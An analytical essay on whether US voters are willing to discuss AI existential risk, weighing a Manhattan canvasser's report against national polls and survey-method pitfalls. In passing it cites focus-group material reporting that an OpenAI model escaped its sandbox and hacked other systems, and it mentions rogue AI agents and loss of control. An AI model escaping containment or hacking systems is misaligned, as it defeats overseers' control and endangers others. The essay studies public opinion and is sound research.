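# Are voters willing to discuss AI risk? The survey and field evidence

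## The claim that voters will talk about AI risk

In spring 2026, a volunteer in Manhattan was canvassing for Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. The volunteer wrote that voters had become "surprisingly open" to talking about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The volunteer thought this change had happened within about six months.

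Judging by 2025, the volunteer had expected to hear "it's a word predictor" (a chatbot only guesses the next word, so it isn't dangerous) or "it's a bubble" (investors are overexcited and the industry will soon collapse). People who believe either have little reason to stand on a street corner discussing extinction. Others in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, had low expectations because they thought people would understand the message and recoil from it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, puts this view most bluntly: people "simply don't react well" to hearing about existential risk, partly because they avoid reminders of death. If so, raising extinction directly with the public may not be a viable strategy.

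These insiders also seem to have misread the public. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast at the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, told Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center that he and almost everyone he talks to about AI are "completely out of touch" with how the public feels about it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* contains a similar complaint, that public frustration with AI is more widespread than the AI safety community seems to realise. So the volunteer may have been surprised partly because he or she guessed wrong to begin with, and only partly because voters had changed.

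### What "AI risk" can mean

The phrase "AI risk" covers harms of very different sizes, from present harms to existential risk. Present harms are those people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children, fraud and loss of privacy. Between the two extremes are misuse and large accidents. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Large accidents can happen without bad intent. For example, an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself as well as answering questions, might make a string of errors in a hospital or a power grid before anyone can step in.

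Specialists categorise this range of risks in different ways. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (such as the effects of widespread AI use on the labour market or on people's ability to make their own choices). They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and class it as a malfunction, along with a chatbot making up a fact. They found scams, fraud and non-consensual intimate images well documented. In February 2026, they judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

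Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a summary of focus groups on political messages about AI, instead sorts AI risks by when they arise. It starts with current problems (jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy). Next are emerging problems, such as an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment, and hacked others. Future catastrophes come last.

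Voters mean different things when they talk about AI risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Yam described what people wrote when Pew let them explain the risks of AI in their own words. When writing about control, some had the killer machine of *Terminator* in mind, while one respondent wrote about a society too slow to regulate. Yam also connected control with the discomfort of not being able to tell whether a human or a computer made something. Wiblin guessed that experts who hear "major harm" think of an AI gone rogue, while most people think of lost jobs and lost human connection. Yam thought he might well be right.

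This makes the volunteer's claim hard to test. If a poll finds that worry about "AI risk" has risen over six months, a round of layoffs could explain the rise even if no more people worry about extinction than before. Conversations can also mislead. A voter who nods when a canvasser says "we could lose control over it" may be thinking of a rogue machine or of her employer's new hiring software. Some readers of the volunteer's post raised much the same objection. To test the claim properly, a researcher has to name the harm and then check whether the voter understood the same one.

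### From answering to acting

Willingness to talk is also only one of several things people conflate when they say the public "cares" about AI. These include answering a question about AI risk, staying in a conversation about it, voicing concern, backing a policy, ranking the issue as a high priority, and taking action.

Answering a survey question takes the least effort. People will answer questions about matters they have never considered, which is why Pew often includes "Not sure" as an option, Yam explained. Staying in a conversation takes a few minutes. "Openness" here means being willing to start talking about AI risk and to keep talking, whatever view the person ends up with. Concern means saying, when asked, that one is worried about AI or about a particular harm from it. Backing a policy means endorsing a remedy as well, but it still requires no sacrifice, since a respondent can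 back ten policies in a row. Salience is how high AI ranks against everything else, and it matters only when a person must choose between issues. Acting means casting a vote, giving money or spending a free evening on the issue.

A hypothetical voter named Ruth, a retired bookkeeper in Manhattan, answers every question a pollster asks her about AI. The next Saturday, she talks with a volunteer outside the supermarket for ten minutes. She says, and means it, that it frightens her to see companies building something they may not be able to control. She firmly believes the government should require safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. But when the volunteer asks what will decide her vote, she says rent, then her husband's medical bills. AI comes perhaps eighth. In the primary she picks the candidate with the better housing plan without checking where anyone stands on AI,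 and she never signs a petition or writes to her representative.

Ruth was honest throughout. A pollster who asked about worry or safety tests would count her as a supporter of AI safety, but a campaign manager looking for people whose vote depended on AI would not count her. The two could disagree about whether "voters care about AI risk" even if both had their facts right.

Not everyone takes these steps in order, either. Someone who refuses to talk to any canvasser may still donate to a group that wants to slow AI down, and someone else may support strict rules mainly because they dislike technology companies.

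### Who answers, and why they say yes

Almost all the evidence comes from small groups of people who stand in for the electorate, so it matters how people got into those groups. For a random sample, a pollster picks people by lottery from a list that covers nearly everybody. Pew draws home addresses, which gives nearly every adult in the United States a chance of selection. A lottery lets a statistician calculate how far chance is likely to move the result from the true figure. If 1,000 people are picked, all of them take part, and the true figure is near 50%, the poll will land within about three percentage points of it in 95 samples out of 100. Halving that error takes four times as many people.

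People choose to join a volunteer online panel, or opt-in panel, rather than being selected at random. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* lists common ways to join, including social media advertisements, websites that reward people for taking surveys, and self-enrolment. Pollsters then weight the answers, so if the panel has too few older people, each older person's answers count for more. Weighting works for traits the pollster has measured but cannot do much about unmeasured ones, such as an unusual fascination with computers. When Pew checked both types of sample against official statistics, the average error of the volunteer samples was about twice that of the randomly selected ones. AI may be a harder subject than most for volunteer panels. According to Pew's *Methods 101*, carefully adjusted volunteer surveys do well on some topics, such as presidential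 approval, but researchers know much less about their accuracy on attitudes to science and technology.

Survey firms disagree about how much the distinction between randomly recruited and volunteer samples should still matter. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, warn that AI-driven fraud has made volunteer samples less certain. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, in effect argue that random recruitment no longer guarantees accuracy. Both pairs have a stake in the dispute, since Bilgen and Dutwin work for NORC, which runs a randomly recruited panel, and Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which conducts surveys of both types.

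Both camps worry about selection bias, the error that arises when the people who answer, stop or attend differ from those who do not. If 200 people walk past a canvasser, 20 stop, and 15 of those say that AI worries them, the canvasser will record a figure of 75%. The true figure among all 200 could be as low as 7.5%, if none of the 180 who kept walking was worried, or as high as 97.5%, if all of them were. Spending a second afternoon on the same corner would not remove the bias. Random samples have the same problem, because most of the people a pollster picks never take part, and in Pew's comparison even the randomly recruited panels contained too many voters. Canvassers can try to correct for the bias by choosing where to go. For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, the canvasser deliberately went to poorer neighbourhoods, but conceded that the people who responded were probably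 still the wealthier residents of each.

Even a perfect sample can give misleading answers because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement just because it is presented. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), suggest that it could be common when people have not met the topic before and fall back on "agree". It also distorts results most when few people hold the belief, since most of those who agree may not actually believe the statement. Existential risk from AI is a new topic to many voters, so answers to agree-or-disagree questions about it deserve some suspicion.

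Hill and Roberts also describe a check for acquiescence, in which a random half of the respondents see the statement and the other half see its reverse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of the first half agree with "AI could wipe out humanity", but only 20% of the second half disagree with "AI could not wipe out humanity". Without acquiescence, the two figures would match, apart from chance. If acquiescence is equally strong in both versions, the best estimate of real belief is the average, 30%, and acquiescence has raised the first figure by ten points and lowered the second by ten. A simpler way to avoid much of the problem is to make people choose between two opposing statements, as Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends.

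A demand effect is a shift in answers towards what respondents think the questioner wants. The presence of another person can make it worse. If a volunteer has just told a stranger how alarming AI is, the stranger can probably guess which answer is welcome. If she then agrees, she may be alarmed too, or she may just be being polite.

To learn whether a message changes people's views, researchers run a randomised experiment. For example, a computer might randomly assign each of 2,000 people to one of two equally likely groups. The first group reads a paragraph on extinction from AI. The second, the control group, reads nothing or something unrelated, such as a paragraph about gardening. Everyone then answers the same question. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in age, politics and prior worry, apart from chance differences. If 46% of the first group and 40% of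 the control group say they are worried, the estimated effect of the paragraph is six percentage points. In groups of this size, chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than about four points.

An experiment of this type can work even in a volunteer panel. *Sampling II*, a text on survey methods, gives the example of an online panel that may overstate support for climate policy but still show the same message effects as a random sample. In the invented experiment, the six-point difference would therefore be more trustworthy than the 46%. Demand effects can still occur if participants guess the study's purpose. Participants also read the paragraph because the study presents it to them, whereas most people approached on the street don't talk beyond a greeting.

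Polls can measure concern and support for a policy, and can also measure salience if they make people choose among issues. Experiments show how a message changes those answers. The way to learn whether people will stay in a conversation is to hold one, at a door, in the street, after a talk or in a focus group. Petitions, donations and votes provide evidence of action, though a ballot doesn't record the voter's reasons.

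## What national polls find, and how much the wording matters

Pollsters have asked Americans how they feel about AI, how fast it should develop and whether it could destroy humanity. No national poll appears to have asked how often people talk about AI with family or friends, or whether they would be comfortable doing so. The closest result comes from the market research firm Talker Research (2026), which found that 54% of the 2,000 American adults it surveyed were "getting tired of hearing" about AI. This is only weak evidence against the volunteer's claim, because someone can be sick of chatbot advertisements and still be glad to discuss whether the technology is dangerous.

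Polls measure concern about AI risk, which is plausible but weak evidence that voters are willing to discuss it. A frightened voter may avoid talking to a canvasser about it, and someone who thinks the danger is nonsense may happily argue for twenty minutes.

### Whether opinion has soured

The volunteer thought voters had changed within about six months, ending in spring 2026. The best-timed poll for checking this is Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,397 adults nationwide by phone in March 2026. It found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

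Answers to Pew's long-running question on AI show no such rise. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure jumped to 52% in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed close to that since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Judging by this series alone, the change the volunteer noticed had happened three years earlier.

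Both results can be right, because people can change their minds in ways that only one of the two questions picks up. For example, a woman who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 may since have seen her employer cut staff and buy an AI system. She would give Pew the same answer as before, because Pew offers no stronger one. But she might have had no opinion in 2025 on Quinnipiac's question of whether AI would harm her daily life, and have formed one by 2026. Quinnipiac's totals fit this explanation. The share with no opinion fell seven points, from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only four, from 38% to 34%. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so chance could explain the four-point fall but hardly the eleven-point rise in the share who expected more harm than good.

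Pew's latest survey shows a similar pattern. In October 2026, Pew asked 5,273 members of its randomly recruited panel how AI would affect specific parts of American life over the next 20 years. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports sharp rises, driven by young adults, in the shares who expected harm to the environment and to school education. More people also worried that AI was moving too fast. Differences between polling firms can't explain the contrast with the flat trend, because both results come from the same panel. The specific questions seem to have detected a change that the general one missed, although some of the change may have come after June.

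The national figure can also hold steady while opinion in different groups moves in opposite directions. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) found that concern was rising among young adults, though the figure for all adults stayed at about half. For the total to stay the same, some older people must have become less concerned.

Opinion may have worsened once and then held steady. When Quinnipiac asked about daily life again in a September 2026 poll, also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, little changed from March.

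Another poll found a much narrower gap on nearly the same subject. In April 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which voters who thought AI hurts people's daily lives outnumbered those who thought it helps by five points, compared with 21 points in Quinnipiac's poll a month earlier. The results may differ because Quinnipiac asked what AI *will* do and Fox asked what it *does*. Another possible reason is that many of Fox's respondents took neither side. On the national economy, for instance, 42% said AI hurts, 27% said it helps, and the other 31% gave some other answer. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 11% had no opinion about daily life.

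The polls partly support the volunteer's impression. By spring 2026, a canvasser was more likely than a year earlier to meet someone who expected AI to do harm. But these questions were about AI in general, not extinction.

### Where the polls agree

One way to find a reliable result is to look for one that holds however the question is worded. In November 2026, Max Roser, the founder of the data website Our World in Data, did this by comparing five recent surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. He chose only surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

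The polls agree that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, but they differ on the size of the gap. Pew found 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, a ratio of almost six to one. Quinnipiac found 55% negative and 34% positive, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. Roser attributed such differences largely to whether a poll offers a middle answer, which 37% of Pew's respondents chose. Gallup also offered one, and again only 9% were positive. Depending on the poll, someone could therefore truthfully say that hardly any Americans are positive about AI or that a third are.

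The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania got a result between these extremes. In its survey of February and March 2026, 17% expected AI's impact to be positive and 42% negative. Annenberg asked about the impact on the United States over the next ten years, so a respondent who liked using AI but feared its effect on the country would count as negative.

Roser also described how opinion had shifted since 2021, when Pew's ratio was about two to one. Pew has changed its wording slightly since then. In 2021, it began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", whereas it now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew treats the answers as one series, and the change from 37% to 52% seems too large for the new wording to explain, but the early and later figures are less comparable than a chart would suggest.

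Not every survey is negative on balance. Talker found 40% positive about AI, 30% negative and 30% neutral. Market researchers often use volunteer panels, which Roser left out of his comparison. As an example of how such panels can go wrong, he cited a poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own panel, the figure was 3%.

Answers are steadier when polls ask about the pace of AI development. In February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In a poll that autumn by AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought development was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).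 YouGov (2026), which polls a volunteer panel, found 71% saying "too fast" in early May. About three weeks later, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and Independents gave the same answer to a similar YouGov question.

People can think AI is developing too fast for very different reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and he pictured an endless line of self-driving trucks on the motorway. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Respondents could rate both as very important, so the poll doesn't show which worried them more.

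Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) found that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. Explaining why in their own words, those with a negative view most often wrote that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026) found that 29% think first of chatbots and 8% of robots and science fiction. A canvasser who opens with extinction is therefore more likely to be talking to someone who thinks first of chatbots than of robots or science fiction.

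### Questions about human survival

Some pollsters have asked about extinction directly, and their results range from about a quarter of the public to nearly three quarters. YouGov (2023) asked the oldest of these questions, polling more than 20,000 adults in April of that year, and repeated it in November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, an article for marketers, reports a late 2024 result for almost the same wording.

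Three newer polls date from 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* presents a poll for the magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results of a Politico poll. Quinnipiac asked about survival in its September poll.

| Poll | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned people were that "AI will cause the end of the human race" (four levels of concern, or not sure) | 20,810 adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned, 13% not sure |
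| YouGov, November 2023 | The same | 1,989 adults | 43% very or somewhat concerned, 11% not sure |
| MarketingProfs, November to December 2024 | How concerned people were about the same possibility | 1,110 adults | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May to June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI could destroy humanity | Americans | About two-thirds at least a moderate risk |
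| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (four levels of concern) | US adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

YouGov also asked a broader question in March 2026, about whether some technology would end the human race, and 41% were concerned.

The 73% and 27% results are compatible, because one person can honestly belong to the first group and not the second. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical bookkeeper, thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Quinnipiac asks how concerned she is that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Even a 2% chance means it could happen, and the stakes are enormous, so she says she is somewhat concerned. When The Argument's pollster asks whether extinction is likely, she says no.

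YouGov's version is harder for her to answer. She might say she is very concerned because extinction would be terrible, or not very concerned because she thinks it is improbable. Two people with identical beliefs could give opposite answers, depending on how they interpret the question. Every question about concern has this ambiguity, including Quinnipiac's.

Quinnipiac also asked about a threat to survival, which humanity could survive, while YouGov asked about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac didn't offer a "not sure" option either, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone who was unsure in YouGov's April 2023 poll had said they were concerned, the total would have been 59%, 14 points short of 73%.

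The remainder could come from the wording, the sample or three years of news. September 2026 was unusual because leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and there had been recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which Quinnipiac mentioned when introducing its results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac found a similar split, with 47% in favour of slowing down and 30% in favour of stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

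It is also possible that some of the 73% did not have extinction firmly in mind. When Quinnipiac asked in March how concerned people were about AI, 38% were very concerned. When it asked about human survival in September, the figure was again 38%. The match may be a coincidence, since the polls used different samples at different times, but it could also mean that many respondents based their September answer on their general feeling about AI.

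Those who did think about survival may have been imagining people misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Both could be existential risks, but only the second resembles the loss of control the volunteer wanted to discuss.

News coverage sometimes dropped these distinctions. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on the Politico poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, but someone who calls a risk moderate is not necessarily terrified of it. Roser was more careful but still went slightly beyond the question when he wrote that 73% "believe there is a risk" to human survival. Quinnipiac had asked how concerned people were, and a person may say "somewhat concerned" without having decided whether there is a risk.

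The extinction polls offer little evidence of a sudden change before spring 2026. YouGov's figure was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November. The survey in late 2024 found 36%, though the pollster may have used different methods. YouGov's broader question found 41% in March 2026. If these numbers are roughly comparable, Americans were no more worried about extinction when the volunteer was canvassing than three years earlier.

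But the volunteer was canvassing in Manhattan, which votes heavily Democratic, and liberals have become more worried that AI could end humanity. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned about this in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The same divide appeared later that month when YouGov asked about AI risks in general. In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

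That is probably the best polling evidence in the volunteer's favour, because it concerns the right risk and the right sort of voter. But the comparison covers three years, so the liberals could have changed their minds gradually, and some of the change may have come with the September news, after the volunteer wrote.

### Putting a number on extinction

Survey estimates of the probability of extinction from AI vary widely, even though a number is less vague than "concerned" or "likely". Two surveys in 2023 produced median estimates of 1% and 15%. (Half of respondents answered above the median and half below.) The 15% came from a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which the most common answer was close to 1%. Few people have practice in telling a 1% chance from a 15% one, particularly for something that has never happened.

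The time frame in the question also matters. When YouGov asked about the next thousand years, 51% thought the end of the human race, from any cause, was at least somewhat likely. Someone who believes nothing lasts forever could agree with that and feel no urgency. Rethink Priorities therefore asked 2,444 adults in April 2023 about extinction from AI within 10 years and, separately, within 50 years. It designed the poll partly to check YouGov's results from earlier that month.

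In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults about the statement and found that a majority agreed and about a quarter disagreed. In a follow-up study, it asked people who disagreed to explain why. The most common reason was that other problems deserved priority, followed by denial that AI would cause extinction.

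The two objections call for different conversations when canvassing. A voter who thinks extinction from AI is impossible may see nothing to talk about, at least until someone explains how it might happen, but one who thinks climate change is more pressing already accepts that global dangers are worth ranking. The volunteer had expected the first objection ("it's a word predictor"), but the second seems to have been more common even in 2023.

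### How firmly people hold these views

Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that on some questions the share of people choosing "not sure" reaches the high teens or low twenties. When a pollster leaves that option out, most of those people pick one of the other answers. On Quinnipiac's question about human survival, only about 2% gave no answer.

Polls on the pace of AI offer slight evidence that people without a view do not inflate the alarming figures. Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and 16% did, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no one undecided. Yet the share saying "too fast" was nearly identical, at 63% and 64%. "About right" was eight points higher in the AP-NORC poll and "too slow" was six points higher, perhaps because people without a view choose the more reassuring answers. But the polls were about seven months apart, and Pew's later survey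 found more worry about pace, so a real increase in worry could have masked some inflation of the "too fast" share.

Yam defends broad questions because many respondents would misunderstand narrow ones. She thinks of a retired aunt who hasn't used a computer at work in at least a decade and would struggle to understand "AI recognises patterns in data". Pew therefore avoids technical terms and asks about general attitudes. Its questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026) also shows some respondents "more excited than concerned" first and others "more concerned than excited" first, so that neither answer gains from its position. These choices are sensible for tracking public mood, but not for distinguishing between specific fears.

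Several polls found more worry among people who said they knew more about AI or used it more often, the reverse of what we'd expect if worry came mostly from ignorance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The 2024 survey found a similar pattern for extinction, with 49% concerned among people who said they knew a great deal and 36% overall. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users weren't simply more anxious about everything. These polls don't prove that learning about AI causes worry, because worried people may read more about it and people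 are poor judges of how much they know.

Wording can also make the same worry look more or less personal. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. At about the same time, Annenberg found that 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, and cut hours are much easier to imagine than an obsolete job. The 11-point difference between the polls is as large as the one-year change in Quinnipiac's headline.

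Acquiescence is harder to detect. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These add up to 121.2%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 21% must have agreed with both. But someone answering carefully could also agree with both, since a technology can have both harmful and valuable unintended outcomes. Statements that conflict make a better test. In the same survey, 45.4% agreed that AI would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. These add up to only 80.3%, so some people may have agreed with both, but the totals don't require it.

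None of the main extinction polls appears to have included such a reversed statement. Quinnipiac didn't ask people to agree or disagree, but its question described only one possible future and invited concern about it. Respondents were also talking to a live interviewer, and may have felt callous saying they were "not concerned at all" about the survival of the human race.

Suspicion is greatest when a campaign group pays for the poll. Demand Progress, an American advocacy group, published Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). One question was whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, with weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users given as examples. A well-informed person could hardly say no, because almost any powerful technology could be used dangerously. The examples also all push respondents toward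 yes.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published another such survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm said it had selected all 2,000 respondents at random and weighted the results to match the national population. But it reached people through text messages and a panel. If the panel's members had volunteered, a random draw from them would still be a sample of volunteers, and the stated margin of error of 2.2 points would be too small.

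Yet the campaign group's figure was lower. In the Bullfinch poll, 63% said AI could be used dangerously, 17% said it could not and 20% were unsure. A year later, Quinnipiac, which had no campaign to promote, found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival, a far more extreme possibility. The answer options probably contributed to the difference, because Bullfinch gave respondents an easy way to say they didn't know.

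## Conversations at the door and in the street

The volunteer in Manhattan was trying to get voters to stop on their way home and discuss AI with a stranger. Polls can't show whether worried voters would do this. The volunteer's report covers around five shifts for Alex Bores within a month. The volunteer had done about 160 hours of persuasive canvassing since 2020 and so could compare these shifts with other campaigns.

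### The volunteer's report

The volunteer offered people campaign flyers and tried to start a longer conversation with anyone who stopped to read one. The volunteer seldom had to wait for the next voter and had four to eight "persuasive" conversations an hour. A conversation counted as persuasive if it ended with the voter taking campaign literature or leaving a name and zip code, and if the volunteer also judged that the voter had become at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores. That judgment was a guess by the same person who had just tried to persuade the voter.

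About 90% of voters had the full conversation. Canvassers normally find out what a voter cares about and connect it to the candidate, but this volunteer picked the subject and the voters went along with it. The volunteer had never seen an issue interest voters this much.

The wording was milder than the term "existential risk" suggests. Voters typically heard that "we could lose control over it" and that AI companies don't know how their own systems work, are going too fast and are in an arms race. The volunteer summed up the approach as "I am alarmed, do you share in my alarm?" Voters didn't have to estimate the probability of extinction or hear the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips destroys the world. The volunteer believed that telling people everyone would die soon would only discourage them. After raising the risks, the volunteer turned to Bores and to policies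 such as holding companies accountable for mass damage.

In reply to a reader, the volunteer said that other volunteers motivated by AI safety had similar numbers of conversations, of similar quality, and also found voters keen to talk about AI and job losses. But the volunteer knew of nobody else who used explicit existential-risk language, so only one person's experience supports the claim about existential risk.

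The volunteer didn't say how many voters the 90% came from. Suppose 90 people stopped and 81 had the full conversation. If those 90 were a random sample of everyone who might stop, chance error would put the true share between roughly 82% and 95%. But if only one passer-by in 20 stopped, 1,800 people passed, and the 81 full conversations amount to 4.5% of them. A larger sample would narrow the first range but provide no information about the 95% who kept walking. Some of them were surely late for work rather than unwilling to discuss AI, so 4.5% would be as poor an estimate of openness as 90%.

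Voters in the district had also probably heard far more about AI than most Americans. According to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, a news report from shortly before the vote, Bores had made AI regulation the central issue of his campaign and featured it heavily in his advertisements. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had put in roughly $12 million for him and $8 million against him. Some voters may have stopped for a Bores flyer because they had already heard so much about AI.

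Canvassers can also get high completion rates without mentioning AI. Swing Left (2025), which organises volunteers for Democratic candidates, ran 25 pilot canvasses in 14 competitive districts, with volunteers trained to listen more than talk. It reported that two-thirds of the people who answered their doors had meaningful conversations of 10 to 15 minutes. Swing Left had a reason to want a good result, because it published the figure while launching a multimillion-dollar programme based on the pilot. Still, a canvasser should expect more people to stay if they have stopped to read a political flyer than if they have just answered the door, whatever the subject, because the flyer readers have already shown some interest and the people at the door don't yet know who is there.

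Canvassing has its own selection bias, because most people don't answer the door. *Five Times As Many Canvassing Conversations* (Schear, 2026) reports that when a canvasser went door to door in Dubuque, Iowa, only 20% of the people on the Democratic Party's list were at home. The list covered about one house in five and left out most Republicans. If two-thirds of those at home had agreed to talk, as in Swing Left's pilot, the canvasser would have talked to about 13% of the people on the list.

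AI stood out compared with the issues in the volunteer's own earlier campaigns, which are the fairest comparison because the same person did the talking. The candidate, the neighbourhood and the year may all have contributed to the difference.

### Whether voters meant the same risk

Some readers of the volunteer's post thought the voters in these conversations were worried about people abusing AI in mundane ways, not about existential risk. One reader argued that most hostility to AI concerns its use by large companies, governments and employers, which ordinary people can't control, so a voter who hears "we could lose control" will think of those institutions. The same reader thought AI taking over the world was such a weird idea that most people would think of it only when discussing a film.

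The reader compared the volunteer to a UFO enthusiast who learns that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem" and concludes that they believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers are concerned that people keep believing in such spaceships.

Some evidence supports this objection. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, held an online focus group with 100 swing voters in June 2026 and concluded that opposition to data centres had less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government. Bores told NOTUS that people would care because AI "is impacting their lives", and gave the example of a child obsessed with a chatbot. A voter who had heard him speak could easily have taken "lose control" in that sense.

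The claim that takeover is too strange to occur to people is weaker. Another reader of the same post said that ordinary people mostly ask whether AI will take their job and whether it will take over the world like Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films, though they take the first question more seriously. Long-term existential risk was also one of the 13 themes in YouGov's analysis of open-ended interviews with Americans about AI. By September 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, described parents who wondered whether AI could end humanity before their children grew up. It appeared some months after the volunteer's shifts, so it can't show what voters were thinking in the spring.

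The volunteer accepted part of the objection, explaining that "surprisingly open" meant only that voters would share a sense of alarm about not controlling AI, not that they agreed about extinction. The volunteer thought this was enough for politics. A voter who fears for her job and a volunteer who fears extinction can both support a candidate who wants safety testing, just as UFO enthusiasts and astronomers who want better telescopes can work together without settling whether aliens exist.

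This is a good argument about coalitions, but it doesn't show what voters meant. It also works only while both sides want the same remedy. The volunteer recognised that a serious movement to stop AI development would break the alliance, because a full stop would by now cause a recession, and people worried about jobs would then oppose it. The alliance could also lead to laws that the volunteer considered irrelevant to existential risk, such as a ban on chatbots giving medical advice.

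The objection shows only that the voters may have meant something mundane. None of the readers was there, and they had no better record of what the voters were thinking than the volunteer did. Canvassers could settle much of the dispute by asking voters who agree one more question, such as "What do you imagine happening?", and writing down the answer.

### Asking 101 people about superhuman AI

The canvasser who surveyed 101 people in New York and New Jersey came closer to asking that question. Like the volunteer, the canvasser was worried about AI, but the survey included people who hadn't stopped for a political flyer. The canvasser and two friends got about half of the responses by ringing doorbells and the rest outdoors, mostly in parks. Around ten respondents spoke only Spanish and took the survey in Spanish.

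The survey described superhuman AI as "far smarter than any human at nearly everything" and said that some companies were trying to build it, so respondents were unlikely to be thinking of an employer's hiring software. Almost all of them worried that such an AI could become too powerful for humans to control. Of the 96 people who gave an opinion on whether companies should develop it, only two wanted them to do so under current rules or as fast as possible.

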